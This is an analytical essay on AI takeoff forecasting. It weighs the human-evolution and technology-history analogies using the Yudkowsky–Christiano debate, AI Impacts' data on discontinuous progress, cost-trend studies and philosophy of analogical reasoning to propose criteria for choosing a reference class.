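# Is AI development more like biological evolution or like engineered technology? Criteria for choosing the comparison

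## The two comparisons and why a choice between them needs criteria

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would come as one sudden jump or a series of smaller improvements. Scott Alexander explains why the difference matters in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten. If AI improves gradually, people will notice that something enormous is happening, they can test systems slightly below human ability, and governments will have time to get involved. If AI jumps, the safety work has to be ready beforehand because there will be no chance for trial and error, and whoever holds the first such system decides what happens next.

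Nobody can study an AI takeoff directly, so people argue from comparisons. One is human evolution, in which an ape not very different from its relatives came to dominate the planet quickly by evolutionary standards. The other is the history of technology, in which ships, computers and chess programs mostly improved gradually.

### Fast and discontinuous

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating "fast" and "discontinuous" as the same idea. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what the past trend would predict. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced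 the same gain. In the record of computer chess ratings, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. The group acknowledges that drawing the trend line takes judgement. It also excludes the first appearance of anything. The first Xootr scooter, for example, took the world's stock of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which on this measure is infinitely many years of progress in a day and is no help in forecasting.

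Continuous progress is progress that stays near the extrapolated trend, however steep the trend. If one program's score doubles every month for a year, from 1 to 4,096, its progress is very fast but continuous, because each month's gain fits the earlier trend. If another program starts at zero and gains one point a year for ten years, and a new release then adds eight points overnight, that jump is an eight-year discontinuity, even though the final score is only 18.

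The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* tries to distinguish these two possibilities, which people often confuse. The usual labels add to the confusion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defends what people call "slow takeoff", by which he means that the world economy will complete a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is a little under 3% growth a year, while doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on his argument, describes his continuous takeoff as much faster than any mainstream view. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which you wouldn't want to ski down even though it is gradual and continuous, with each point only slightly higher or lower than the point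 a millimetre away.

### How the dispute ran from 2008 to 2021

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated the question on a blog. Hanson expected a change spread over decades, while Yudkowsky thought the step from human-like AI to something vastly smarter could take between a few hours and a few years. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky reviewed most of the historical analogies that each side still uses and concluded that they contradicted one another too much to settle anything. In February 2018 AI Impacts published its review of the arguments for a discontinuity, and Christiano published his essay "Takeoff Speeds" at almost the same time. The post that introduced the review, *Will AI see sudden progress?*, calls the debate up to then disappointing because hardly anyone had changed their mind. In September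 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay passage by passage on a chat server, then argued with him about it. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), remains the fullest statement of the disagreement. The two men are closer than their roles in it suggest, since Christiano defended gradual change, as Hanson had, but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### The evolution comparison

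Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of the human effect on the environment. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet with some added know-how the same brains could master physics, chemistry and metallurgy and build a nuclear plant. Because selection works by adding genes, and not very many at a time, he infers that for some possible minds a small change of design opens up a huge range of abilities at once. If evolution could stumble on such a change while selecting for something else, AI researchers might too, and the system they had built just before it would show little sign of the abilities to come.

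The biological facts behind this are broadly correct. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average brain volume of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living humans, a ratio of a little over three. It also reports about four-fold growth within the human line over seven million years. That figure best fits Ice Age members of our species, whose brains averaged 1,499 millilitres, because human brains have shrunk since.

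*Parting ways* (d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues, 2026) collected 202 published molecular estimates of the date of the split, which average 6.8 million years ago. Pooling only the studies based on whole genomes gave 8.0 million. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimated a more recent split, 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. It also found more difference between the genomes than earlier estimates had, which is a reason not to rely on any single percentage of shared DNA. Yudkowsky's 95% is in any case a guess about brain design, which no genome study could confirm.

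Whether seven million years of human evolution is a short time depends on the starting point. Astral Codex Ten measures from the Cambrian burst of animal evolution 500 million years ago, which makes the human period 1.4% of the whole. Measured from the split between apes and Old World monkeys, which early molecular studies assumed happened 30 million years ago, the same period is nearly a quarter. The human conquest of the planet looks abrupt by either measure, since most of it came at the very end, but the claim that "the gap between chimpanzees and humans is tiny" is weaker than it sounds.

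A second version of the comparison rests on brain size alone. According to Astral Codex Ten, the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. On this reasoning, if an AI is scaled up enough times, one of the increases will produce a similar leap in ability.

The fossils pose a problem for this version. Tattersall and colleagues describe brain growth as episodic and irregular. They point out that the first stone tools, more than 2.8 million years old, came from creatures with brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and that their brains did not grow afterwards. They also think that modern human thinking arose from a departure from the trend towards bigger brains, probably through the invention of language. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase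 has emerged from within-species encephalization*, read the record differently. They conclude that most of the growth happened within species and sped up in the more recent ones. If Tattersall and colleagues are right, brain size and ability did not increase together at the moments that matter most. Yudkowsky's own version requires only that a small change of design have large effects, so it is compatible with either reading.

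### The technology comparison

Hanson modelled AI on the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. People invented gears, then steam engines, then railways, each building on the last, and the world changed over some decades, with no single day on which industrialisation happened. Building on this picture, Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing almost as much growth and military power as the better one would. The best system would therefore enter a world that its predecessors had already transformed.

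AI Impacts uses the example of an audio player to explain why technological progress is usually gradual. A new player can spread to millions of computers overnight because copying software costs almost nothing, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse, so the improvement is small. The group also reports that large discontinuities are rare in the history of technology. It found no argument convincing enough to expect one around AGI, but it considers the question open.

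Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's second step. He accepts that there is nearly always a slightly worse version if you look hard enough, but he denies that a system with nearly all of the ingredients must have nearly all of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear pile in Chicago could sustain a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could, and it was useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. This second step is the main disagreement between the two sides, and many of their exchanges about particular inventions are attempts to settle it by example.

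Christiano answers the chimpanzee case by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at, whereas AI companies will select for usefulness. AI Impacts gives the same answer and adds that perhaps humans owe their success less to better individual brains than to language and the sharing of inventions across a group. Yudkowsky replied that explaining away the one known case of general intelligence does not justify assuming smooth progress. He complained that Christiano went back to a comfortable default and never worked out what curve AI should follow. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to assuming a sudden jump, because nuclear piles and aeroplanes show only that some technologies are useless below a certain point, not that AI is one of them.

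### Reference classes, and how to choose between them

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to forecast it from their record. Someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take can usefully look at how long other people's took, because nobody seriously disputes what counts as a kitchen renovation. With AI, every side can find a class that supports its view. Astral Codex Ten calls this "reference class tennis" and parodies it by arguing that AI will be slow because it is an invention like the computer, or fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb, or slow because it will sit in a hard case and resemble a turtle.

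As precedents for AI, Yudkowsky favours Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, the game-playing program AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and humans compared with chimpanzees. Christiano favours the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, computers, ships, chess engines and the growth of the world economy. All but one of Yudkowsky's cases are technologies, so asking whether AI is more like biology or engineering is too crude. We need to know which features of a case produce a sudden jump. Christiano uses chess as an example of gradual progress, although AI Impacts took its textbook example of a discontinuity from chess ratings. Both can be right, since a record may be smooth over decades and still contain a five-year step. Even a single case therefore needs criteria to determine which view it supports.

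One way to choose between the comparisons is by structural criteria, meaning features of how a process works rather than of its results. Sorting cases by their results would be circular, because the result is what the forecaster wants to know. The features must belong to the optimising process, meaning whatever generates and selects variants, whether that is natural selection, an engineering industry, or AI research together with the training of AI systems.

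Five such criteria appear in the arguments. The first is what the process selects for, because an ability that is not selected for can lie dormant and then appear all at once. The second is competition, since many rivals trying hard will tend to pick up easy gains before these accumulate into a large one. The third is the speed of feedback, because a process with quick feedback can take many small steps in the time a slow one needs for a single step. The fourth is whether outsiders can see intermediate versions, meaning working systems weaker than the one they are forecasting, which give them a trend to extrapolate and some warning. The fifth is whether a product speeds up the making of its successors, as an AI that does AI research would. If it does, the old rate of progress may be a poor guide to the next.

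Nobody has agreed on these five criteria as a list. They are scattered through Christiano's 2018 essay, the 2021 exchange and related writing, often as a single step in an argument about something else. They also overlap, since an industry with many competitors usually has a clear target, and the same fact should not be counted twice. Some of them may affect how fast AI improves but have little to do with whether progress jumps. AI Impacts points out that a self-improvement feedback loop, in which each step comes a little faster than the last, is not strictly a discontinuity, though it could look much like one from the outside.

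Before applying the criteria, a forecaster has to define what the forecast is about and put numbers on what each comparison predicts. Otherwise the two sides will keep agreeing about the facts and arguing about the word "sudden". It then makes sense to test whether each criterion deserves any weight before applying the five to AI one by one. The doubt that AI Impacts raised about group intelligence leads to a third comparison, with cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that grow over generations because people copy and add to what others learned. The last steps are to decide whether and how to combine the comparisons, and to check the result against the record of the leading AI systems from 2024 to 2026.

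## Fixing the forecast and putting numbers on each comparison

Anyone who forecasts sudden progress has to specify which quantity will jump and which period of past data is used to set the expected rate. Either choice can determine the answer before anyone examines the evidence about AI.

### Choosing the quantity and the curve

The SS *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) compared her with the Royal Navy's biggest warships because AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships. If ship size grows exponentially, meaning by a constant percentage each year, she was around 400 years ahead of trend. But the warships' sizes fit a hyperbolic curve better, in which the percentage itself keeps rising until the curve reaches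 infinity at a definite date. Against that curve, she was only 11 or 13 years early.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that the *Great Eastern* could hardly have come earlier relative to the hyperbolic trend, which implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. As far as Grace could tell, it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. The hyperbola fitted the past better but forecast the future very badly. Someone who uses it to call the *Great Eastern* unremarkable is relying on a trend that broke within about a decade.

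Changing the quantity can matter even more than changing the curve. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of trend for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The period each trend line covers also matters. With one straight line through all the land speed records, no car is more than ten years ahead of trend, but with several shorter lines, there are four jumps of between 12 and 25 years.

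Human evolution has the same problem. Brain volume followed something like a trend, if Püschel and colleagues read the fossils correctly, but human effects on the environment were almost nil and then became large. The evolution comparison predicts a jump only in those effects, so anyone who applies it to AI has to say whether they are forecasting the abilities of AI systems or their effects on the world.

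Christiano chose the second, since his test for a gradual takeoff looks for a four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling. Statisticians could settle this, unlike most claims in the debate. But a gain inside a laboratory enters world output only after firms use it, and the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Suppose output grows by 3%, 10% and 30% in successive years, and then by 100%. The growth rate roughly triples every year, a pattern that an economist could extrapolate. Yet output has risen by only about half in the four years before it doubles, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the test. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a single AI system might arrive twenty years ahead of trend and then spread through the economy slowly enough to be classed as gradual.

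Progress that looks gradual to specialists can look sudden to everyone else. European shipwrights saw their ships improve over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. Similarly, a trend that a few specialists can extrapolate gives little warning to a government that has never heard of it. It may therefore be worth making two forecasts, one of technical progress and one of when people outside the field will notice it.

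A forecast about AI systems should also state which systems it compares. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes Grace, who says she usually takes a discontinuity to mean one system doing much better than the one before it. She sees no reason to care about a sudden improvement partway through training unless it leaves the finished system far ahead of its predecessor.

### Measuring a jump in years

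The unit in all these figures is years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains the calculation with an invented case. Five years ago a record stood at 600 units, and it had been rising by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units is worth 100 years at the old rate, but five of those years have passed anyway, so the development came 95 years early. In general:

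years early = (new value − last value) ÷ old gain per year − years elapsed

For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms of the values. With the numbers above, exponential growth gives about 81 years, so the choice of curve makes little difference here.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 to 564 metres, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, an increase that would have taken over a century at the old rate.

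AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. When progress speeds up, the researchers wait for two jumps in a row before they accept a new, faster trend. If a field stands still for a hundred years and then makes up all the missing progress at once, they record no discontinuity, because the field has only returned to its old trend. They call a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. They call a jump robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it.

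For very large jumps, the result depends heavily on the choice of curve. Grace writes that explosives took about a thousand years to go from 0.5 to 2 times the power of TNT, weight for weight, before the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. If the earlier progress was exponential, power doubled twice in a thousand years, and the bomb, which added about eleven more doublings, came some 5,600 years early. AI Impacts got 7,000 years from its fuller data, which is the same order of magnitude. If the earlier progress was linear, the bomb came about three million years early.

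The unit also makes jumps in fast-moving fields look small. A thousand-fold leap counts as about a thousand years of progress where the best result doubles every century, but only about ten where it doubles every year. AI is a fast-moving field, so a record with no ten-year jumps could still include some very startling new systems.

### How often technology has jumped

AI Impacts started from about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. Some came from a bounty and from questions on Facebook and Quora, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They were looking for jumps, in other words, and they could only use cases for which data existed. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and twelve, or 32%, contained a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the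 large robust ones:

| Event | Quantity | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
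| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these are weak evidence about useful progress. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which the Germans used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that guns of that reach might have been feasible for some time but not worth building. The superconductor is more interesting for AI because it came from a new family of materials, and the record temperature then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

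That seems to be common. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace offers this as a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should expect faster progress to follow, not a return to the old trend.

Neither AI trend in the study had a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, which Grace describes as so smooth that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. The other was image recognition in the ImageNet competition, where the neural network AlexNet came only a few years ahead of trend in 2012. But that trend was based on just two years of earlier results, which is a weak basis for judging what was normal. Particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables also improved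 smoothly. Deaths from syphilis fell smoothly too, though one might have expected penicillin to cause a break.

Jumps were much more common in some kinds of trend than in others. Sixteen trends tracked a product feature that was desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. They averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends came close to measuring what the product was for, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and they had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Six trends is a small sample, though, and a few ship and building records account for many of the jumps among the sixteen.

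The 32% is best read as a loose upper bound. AI Impacts chose the trends because they looked abrupt, and a random sample would presumably contain fewer jumps. But it followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which would make the figure too low. Grace would be surprised if more work changed the list of ten by more than three entries.

For takeoff, it also matters when a jump happens, because AI progress would have to leap over the whole region around human ability. The study found roughly one large robust jump per thousand years of trend, which would make one in any given twenty years about 2% likely. But each large jump covers a lot of progress, and on average these jumps made up 14% of all the progress in a trend. The 14% is therefore the more relevant number for the chance that AI will cross a particular level of ability inside a jump. It's an upper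 bound for the same reason as the 32%.

AI Impacts had earlier called such jumps rare. After the larger study, Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though "still not that common".

### A sample that nobody picked for its jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *Added techprior database* (2020) by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read quickly about each one and judged that nineteen seemed to have had a discontinuity, thirteen might have had one, and eighteen probably had not. He called twelve of the jumps big, which is 24% of the fifty technologies. These include aviation, printing, radar and aluminium.

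His lower figure of 8% comes from applying the AI Impacts standard. About a third of that group's trends had a large robust jump, so he guessed that a third of his twelve would meet the same standard, leaving four out of fifty. He thought this might be too strict, because requiring a clear earlier trend excludes real jumps with poor records, such as the fall in book prices after the European printing press.

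One of the AI Impacts researchers replied that the estimate was reasonable but possibly too high. The one-third figure described trends that had already passed a first round of checking, so it could not be applied directly to a general list. The two projects had eight technologies in common, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of them, which if anything suggested a survival rate above a third. But many entries on Sempere's list were whole fields, such as robotics, and a field can easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare in any single technology. Sempere then split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because it rests on fifty cases and one judge.

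He raised the 8% to about 30% for AI, with perhaps a 2% chance per year if a jump was coming at all. He said he had no principled method for the adjustment. I trust the range of 8% to 24% more than the 30%, though it is still the chance of a jump at any point in a technology's history.

### Cost trends and their surprises

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They forecast each technology's costs from past dates by working out the average yearly change over the previous five years and projecting it up to twenty years ahead. Comparing these projections with the actual costs gave them 6,391 forecast errors.

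Their model is a random walk with drift. The logarithm of this year's cost equals last year's, plus a steady trend, plus a random shock. Suppose the forecaster uses *m* past yearly changes to look *τ* years ahead. The average squared error, in units of the technology's own yearly variation, should then be:

(*m* − 1) ÷ (*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*² ÷ *m*)

The first *τ* accounts for shocks that accumulate over time, and *τ*² ÷ *m* accounts for the chance that the forecaster misjudged the trend from a short record. With five past changes, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten years ahead, so the typical error grows about five-fold. The real squared errors were about twice as large, and the model matched them once Farmer and Lafond allowed a shock in one year to carry over partly into the next.

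They found little sign of the occasional enormous errors that discontinuities would produce. Trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to ruin the forecasts. Technologies that improved faster also varied more. On their fitted line, a technology whose cost falls by about 10% a year has a typical yearly shock about equal to one year of progress. A ten-year jump in a single year would be ten times the typical shock, which this model makes practically impossible.

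The two samples lean in opposite directions, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict those of AI Impacts. AI Impacts looked for jumps, while Farmer and Lafond dropped the thirteen technologies without a clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. Farmer and Lafond also measured only cost, and nuclear weapons would not stand out in a record of cost. For AI, this suggests that a quantity like the price of a given level of performance will probably follow its trend, with wide swings if the trend is steep. A jump is much more likely in the record score on a single feature.

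### Why evolution gives no rate

No comparable percentages exist for evolution. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points before it calls anything a discontinuity, and a technological species has arisen only once, on the only planet anyone has studied closely. We can tell from that single case that it is possible, but not how often it happens.

The evolution of human intelligence is also a biased case. In their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examine the argument that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They are concerned about observer selection, which means that any creatures intelligent enough to wonder about their origins will find that evolution produced intelligence where they live. They would find this whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or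 one in a billion billion, so we can't infer from our own ancestry which is true.

Octopuses and crows are better evidence than our own lineage, because they evolved problem-solving separately from apes and our existence did not depend on their success. But neither built a civilisation, so they are evidence only about the early steps towards intelligence, not the last step, which is the one people compare with AI.

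Observer selection is less of a problem for the claim about speed. A species that took fifty million years to rise could ask the same question, so the quickness of our own rise is still a real observation. But anyone who asks is looking back from the end of the curve, where even steady exponential growth seems to have happened mostly in the recent past. Yudkowsky can fairly use the human case to show that a modest change of design may have enormous effects. Any probability that he or anyone else gives for the same thing happening with AI depends entirely on how closely they think AI development resembles natural selection.

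## Testing whether a criterion deserves any weight

AI development resembles natural selection in some respects and engineering in others, but most of these resemblances have no bearing on how abruptly AI will improve. Brains and AI systems both run on electrical signals, for example, and that doesn't help anyone forecast takeoff. A feature should pass four tests before a forecaster uses it to choose between the two comparisons:

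1. Mechanism: someone can explain how the feature makes progress smoother or more abrupt.
2. Contrast: the feature differs between human evolution and ordinary technology.
3. Measurement: someone can measure it for AI before anyone knows the outcome.
4. Commitment: the forecaster chose it before seeing which answer it gives.

A criterion needs contrast because a feature that evolution and technology share can't favour either comparison when we find it in AI. The feature may still matter to the forecast. For example, technology has thresholds just as evolution does, since an atomic pile is useless below a critical size. But a threshold in AI would be a reason to expect a jump under either comparison. The other three tests need more explanation.

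### Why counting resemblances fails

An argument from analogy takes two things that are alike in some known respects and infers that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other. Textbooks often advise that more similarities make for a stronger argument. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold is bad for life, so the extra resemblance makes life on Mars today less likely.

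The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that the known similarities between two cases must be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and that the new case must not lack any essential part of that causal connection. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, and the model was fruitful. On Hesse's account, it became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

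Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) turns this into a procedure. The arguer first explains how the known features lead to the result in the familiar case, which shows which features are critical, and then checks whether the new case lacks any of them. Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee argument has this form. The critical feature is that evolution did not select for human abilities, whereas AI development does.

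It may be too strict to demand a known mechanism. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory "electrical fluid", including colour, crooked path and smell. The laboratory fluid was also attracted to pointed metal, so he guessed that lightning would be too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a plausible argument because the correlation was strong. A feature that had accompanied jumps in many past technologies would deserve some weight on the same grounds. Human evolution happened only once, so nobody can find such a correlation in it.

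The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can justify an analogy. He thinks each such inference depends on some fact about the particular subject (Bartha 2020, *Norton's material theory of analogy*). Galileo saw points of light on the dark side of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and inferred that there were mountains. He was right because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on the earth. If Norton is correct, the four tests can rule out bad criteria, but a good one also needs a fact about how AI development works.

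### The reference class problem

Committing to a class matters because the choice of class can determine the answer. The surveys by AI Impacts and Sempere put the chance of a large jump anywhere from 8% to 32%, while the two AI trends alone would put it at zero. AI belongs, or could belong, to all of these classes.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. They have usually treated it as a difficulty for defining probability as a frequency, since a frequency is always relative to some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including the view that probability is a personal degree of belief. So even a forecaster's subjective estimate depends on how they classified the case.

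Insurers can partly get around the problem because they make thousands of predictions and can see which way of grouping their customers works best. AI takeoff would happen once, so nobody will have a record of earlier takeoffs to check the grouping against.

In reference class tennis, each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. An exchange between Christiano and one of his readers during the 2021 discussion shows how this can happen even when both sides are careful. Christiano expected smooth progress in crowded fields and big jumps only in neglected ones. The reader objected that this depends on how the field is defined. Few people were trying to build heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers started, but flight in general was somewhat crowded if it includes balloons and airships. If a small team made a sudden leap to very powerful AI using some unexpected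 "Technology X", someone could defend Christiano's rule by saying that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

Christiano answered with a falsifiable claim. He would be surprised if a neglected technology rapidly overtook the best existing methods at something people care a lot about, even something as broad as making money. New technologies usually start out worse than what they replace, and in big fields people invest heavily in them well before they catch up. Observers can therefore see the performance of the old and new technologies converge smoothly and have time to prepare. His examples included solar power, digital computers and deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems.

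Another participant added that progress looks jumpier the more narrowly you define the field, because many separate advances average out in a broad field. The reader accepted this but thought the average could hide what matters. For example, the atomic bomb might be a rather small jump when averaged over all branches of military technology.

Christiano's answer is better than most in this debate because he specified a quantity and a class of tasks in advance. The five criteria in this report are weaker in this respect, and most of them strictly fail, because people already arguing for one side proposed them, often to explain away the other side's best example. A forecaster can partly fix this by writing down how to measure each criterion, and which result would favour which comparison, before looking at the data on AI. It also helps to try the criteria on technologies that neither side picked,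 such as those Sempere used.

### What an untested list is good for

A catalogue of comparisons between AI and evolution, compiled in 2021 from blog posts and online comments, contains seven analogies and seven disanalogies. Each has a certainty score out of five. The score records how sure the compiler was that the entry is an analogy or a disanalogy, not how much it says about takeoff. These six entries show the difference:

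| Entry | Type | Score | Supports | Problem or merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timescales | Analogy | 4 | Sudden progress | Describes the result, not the process |
| Computation needed | Analogy | 4 | Neither | Bears on when AI arrives, not how abruptly |
| Number of neurons | Analogy | 4 | Neither | No mechanism for a jump |
| Thresholds | Analogy | 4 | Sudden progress | Has a mechanism, but some technologies have thresholds too |
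| Changing selection pressures | Disanalogy | 4 | Gradual progress | Has a mechanism and a contrast |
| Drivers of an intelligence explosion | Disanalogy | 5 | Sudden progress | Has a mechanism, but evolution largely lacked it |

The seven analogies have a total score of 25 and the seven disanalogies a total of 20, but even if every score were right, these totals wouldn't show that AI is somewhat more like evolution than not. The neuron entry compares brains and AI systems by size, but African elephants have about 250 billion neurons to our 86 billion and aren't thought to be three times as intelligent. The entry also has no obvious implication for whether progress comes in jumps. Some disanalogies make sudden progress more likely. The last entry in the table, for example, covers ways in which AI could improve faster than brains did, such as copying itself exactly or rewriting its own code.

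The catalogue is still useful as a checklist because it makes considerations harder to overlook and includes objections to each entry. It also separates the process that searches for an intelligence from the intelligence it finds, and both of these from their effects on the world. This helps with structural criteria, which have to describe the search, so timescales, for example, are ruled out because they belong with the effects. The compiler favoured evolution as a source of plausible scenarios rather than precise numbers, and had no firm view on how much weight to give it. That caution is reasonable, since listing considerations can't establish a weight.

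### Five practical tests for a singularity

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a different set of tests, intended to show whether AI is following the normal course of a technology or heading for a "singularity", a break after which familiar trends and institutions stop working. AI remains normal if:

- simple models that predict performance from scale keep working (forecastability);
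- systems do not materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight (self-improvement loop);
- audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm (governance);
- computing power, energy and data still limit progress (resources);
- labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years and are not overwhelmed within months (absorption).

Forecastability is the easiest criterion to measure, since developers can compare each new system with the prediction. It also does fairly well on commitment, because Makrehchi decided in advance that "abrupt failures across domains" would support the singularity view. But he gives no threshold, so a forecaster could dismiss a bad miss as noise. The more serious problem is that forecastability is smooth progress, or something very close to it, rather than a cause of it. A run of accurate predictions shows that AI has been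 continuous so far but gives no reason to expect that to continue, and the test can detect a jump only after it has happened. Forecastability also lacks contrast, since nobody was around to forecast the rise of humans. It is a decent way to notice a jump, but not a criterion for choosing a comparison.

The self-improvement test does better on mechanism, although the mechanism leads more directly to acceleration than to a discontinuity. Self-improvement can be measured in principle, but Makrehchi doesn't specify how large an improvement must be to count as "material" or how little supervision counts as none.

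Natural selection produced brains that could not redesign natural selection, while engineers have long used computers to design better computers. In this respect, an AI that improves itself is more like technology than like evolution, even though people usually cite self-improvement as a reason to expect sudden progress. Evidence of strong recursive improvement in AI should therefore raise estimates of how fast it will progress, but it doesn't show that the evolution comparison was right.

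Two of the other tests, governance and absorption, mostly measure how well society copes. A slow enough government can fail to cope even with steady progress, so these tests don't reveal much about the process. Makrehchi also concludes that history contains no true singularities, arguing that institutions eventually absorbed even the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. But if a break had destroyed all institutions, nobody would have been left to record it. Nuclear weapons are on his list of governable transitions and are also the largest jump in AI Impacts' table. Both descriptions are fair, because the first is about politics and the second is about explosive power.

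### Whether to use reference classes at all

Yudkowsky would object to much of this. Since his 2008 debate with Hanson, he has argued that past cases are a good guide only to problems with similar causes, such as predicting whether the next software project will finish late. He thinks that when something is really new, people end up arguing about which cases are similar, so it is better to work out the causes and draw rough conclusions from them.

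Christiano's reader made the point with a thought experiment about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. If physicists had good reason to fear that such a machine could create a dangerous black hole, people should look at the physics. They shouldn't be reassured that it cost only a tiny fraction of world output, even if no project that cheap had ever destroyed anything. Christiano replied that he was predicting fairly continuous progress in AI performance, not that AI would be safe.

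The objection is right that a well-understood mechanism should outweigh a reference class. If an engineer can show that a bridge will fall, it doesn't matter how many similar bridges are still standing. But people learn about mechanisms from past cases too. Before anyone had built an atomic pile large enough to sustain a chain reaction, physicists could predict that one would work because they had measured how many neutrons escape when a uranium atom splits. Every part of their argument came from experiments on smaller things.

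Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons were an exception to gradual progress, and says that one could make excellent arguments for expecting that exception. He has not seen comparable arguments for AI. Asking for such arguments seems the right standard, though people can disagree about what counts as comparable. Yudkowsky offers a mechanism of sorts when he claims that a small design change can unlock a huge range of abilities, but his main evidence for it is human evolution, so he relies on past cases too.

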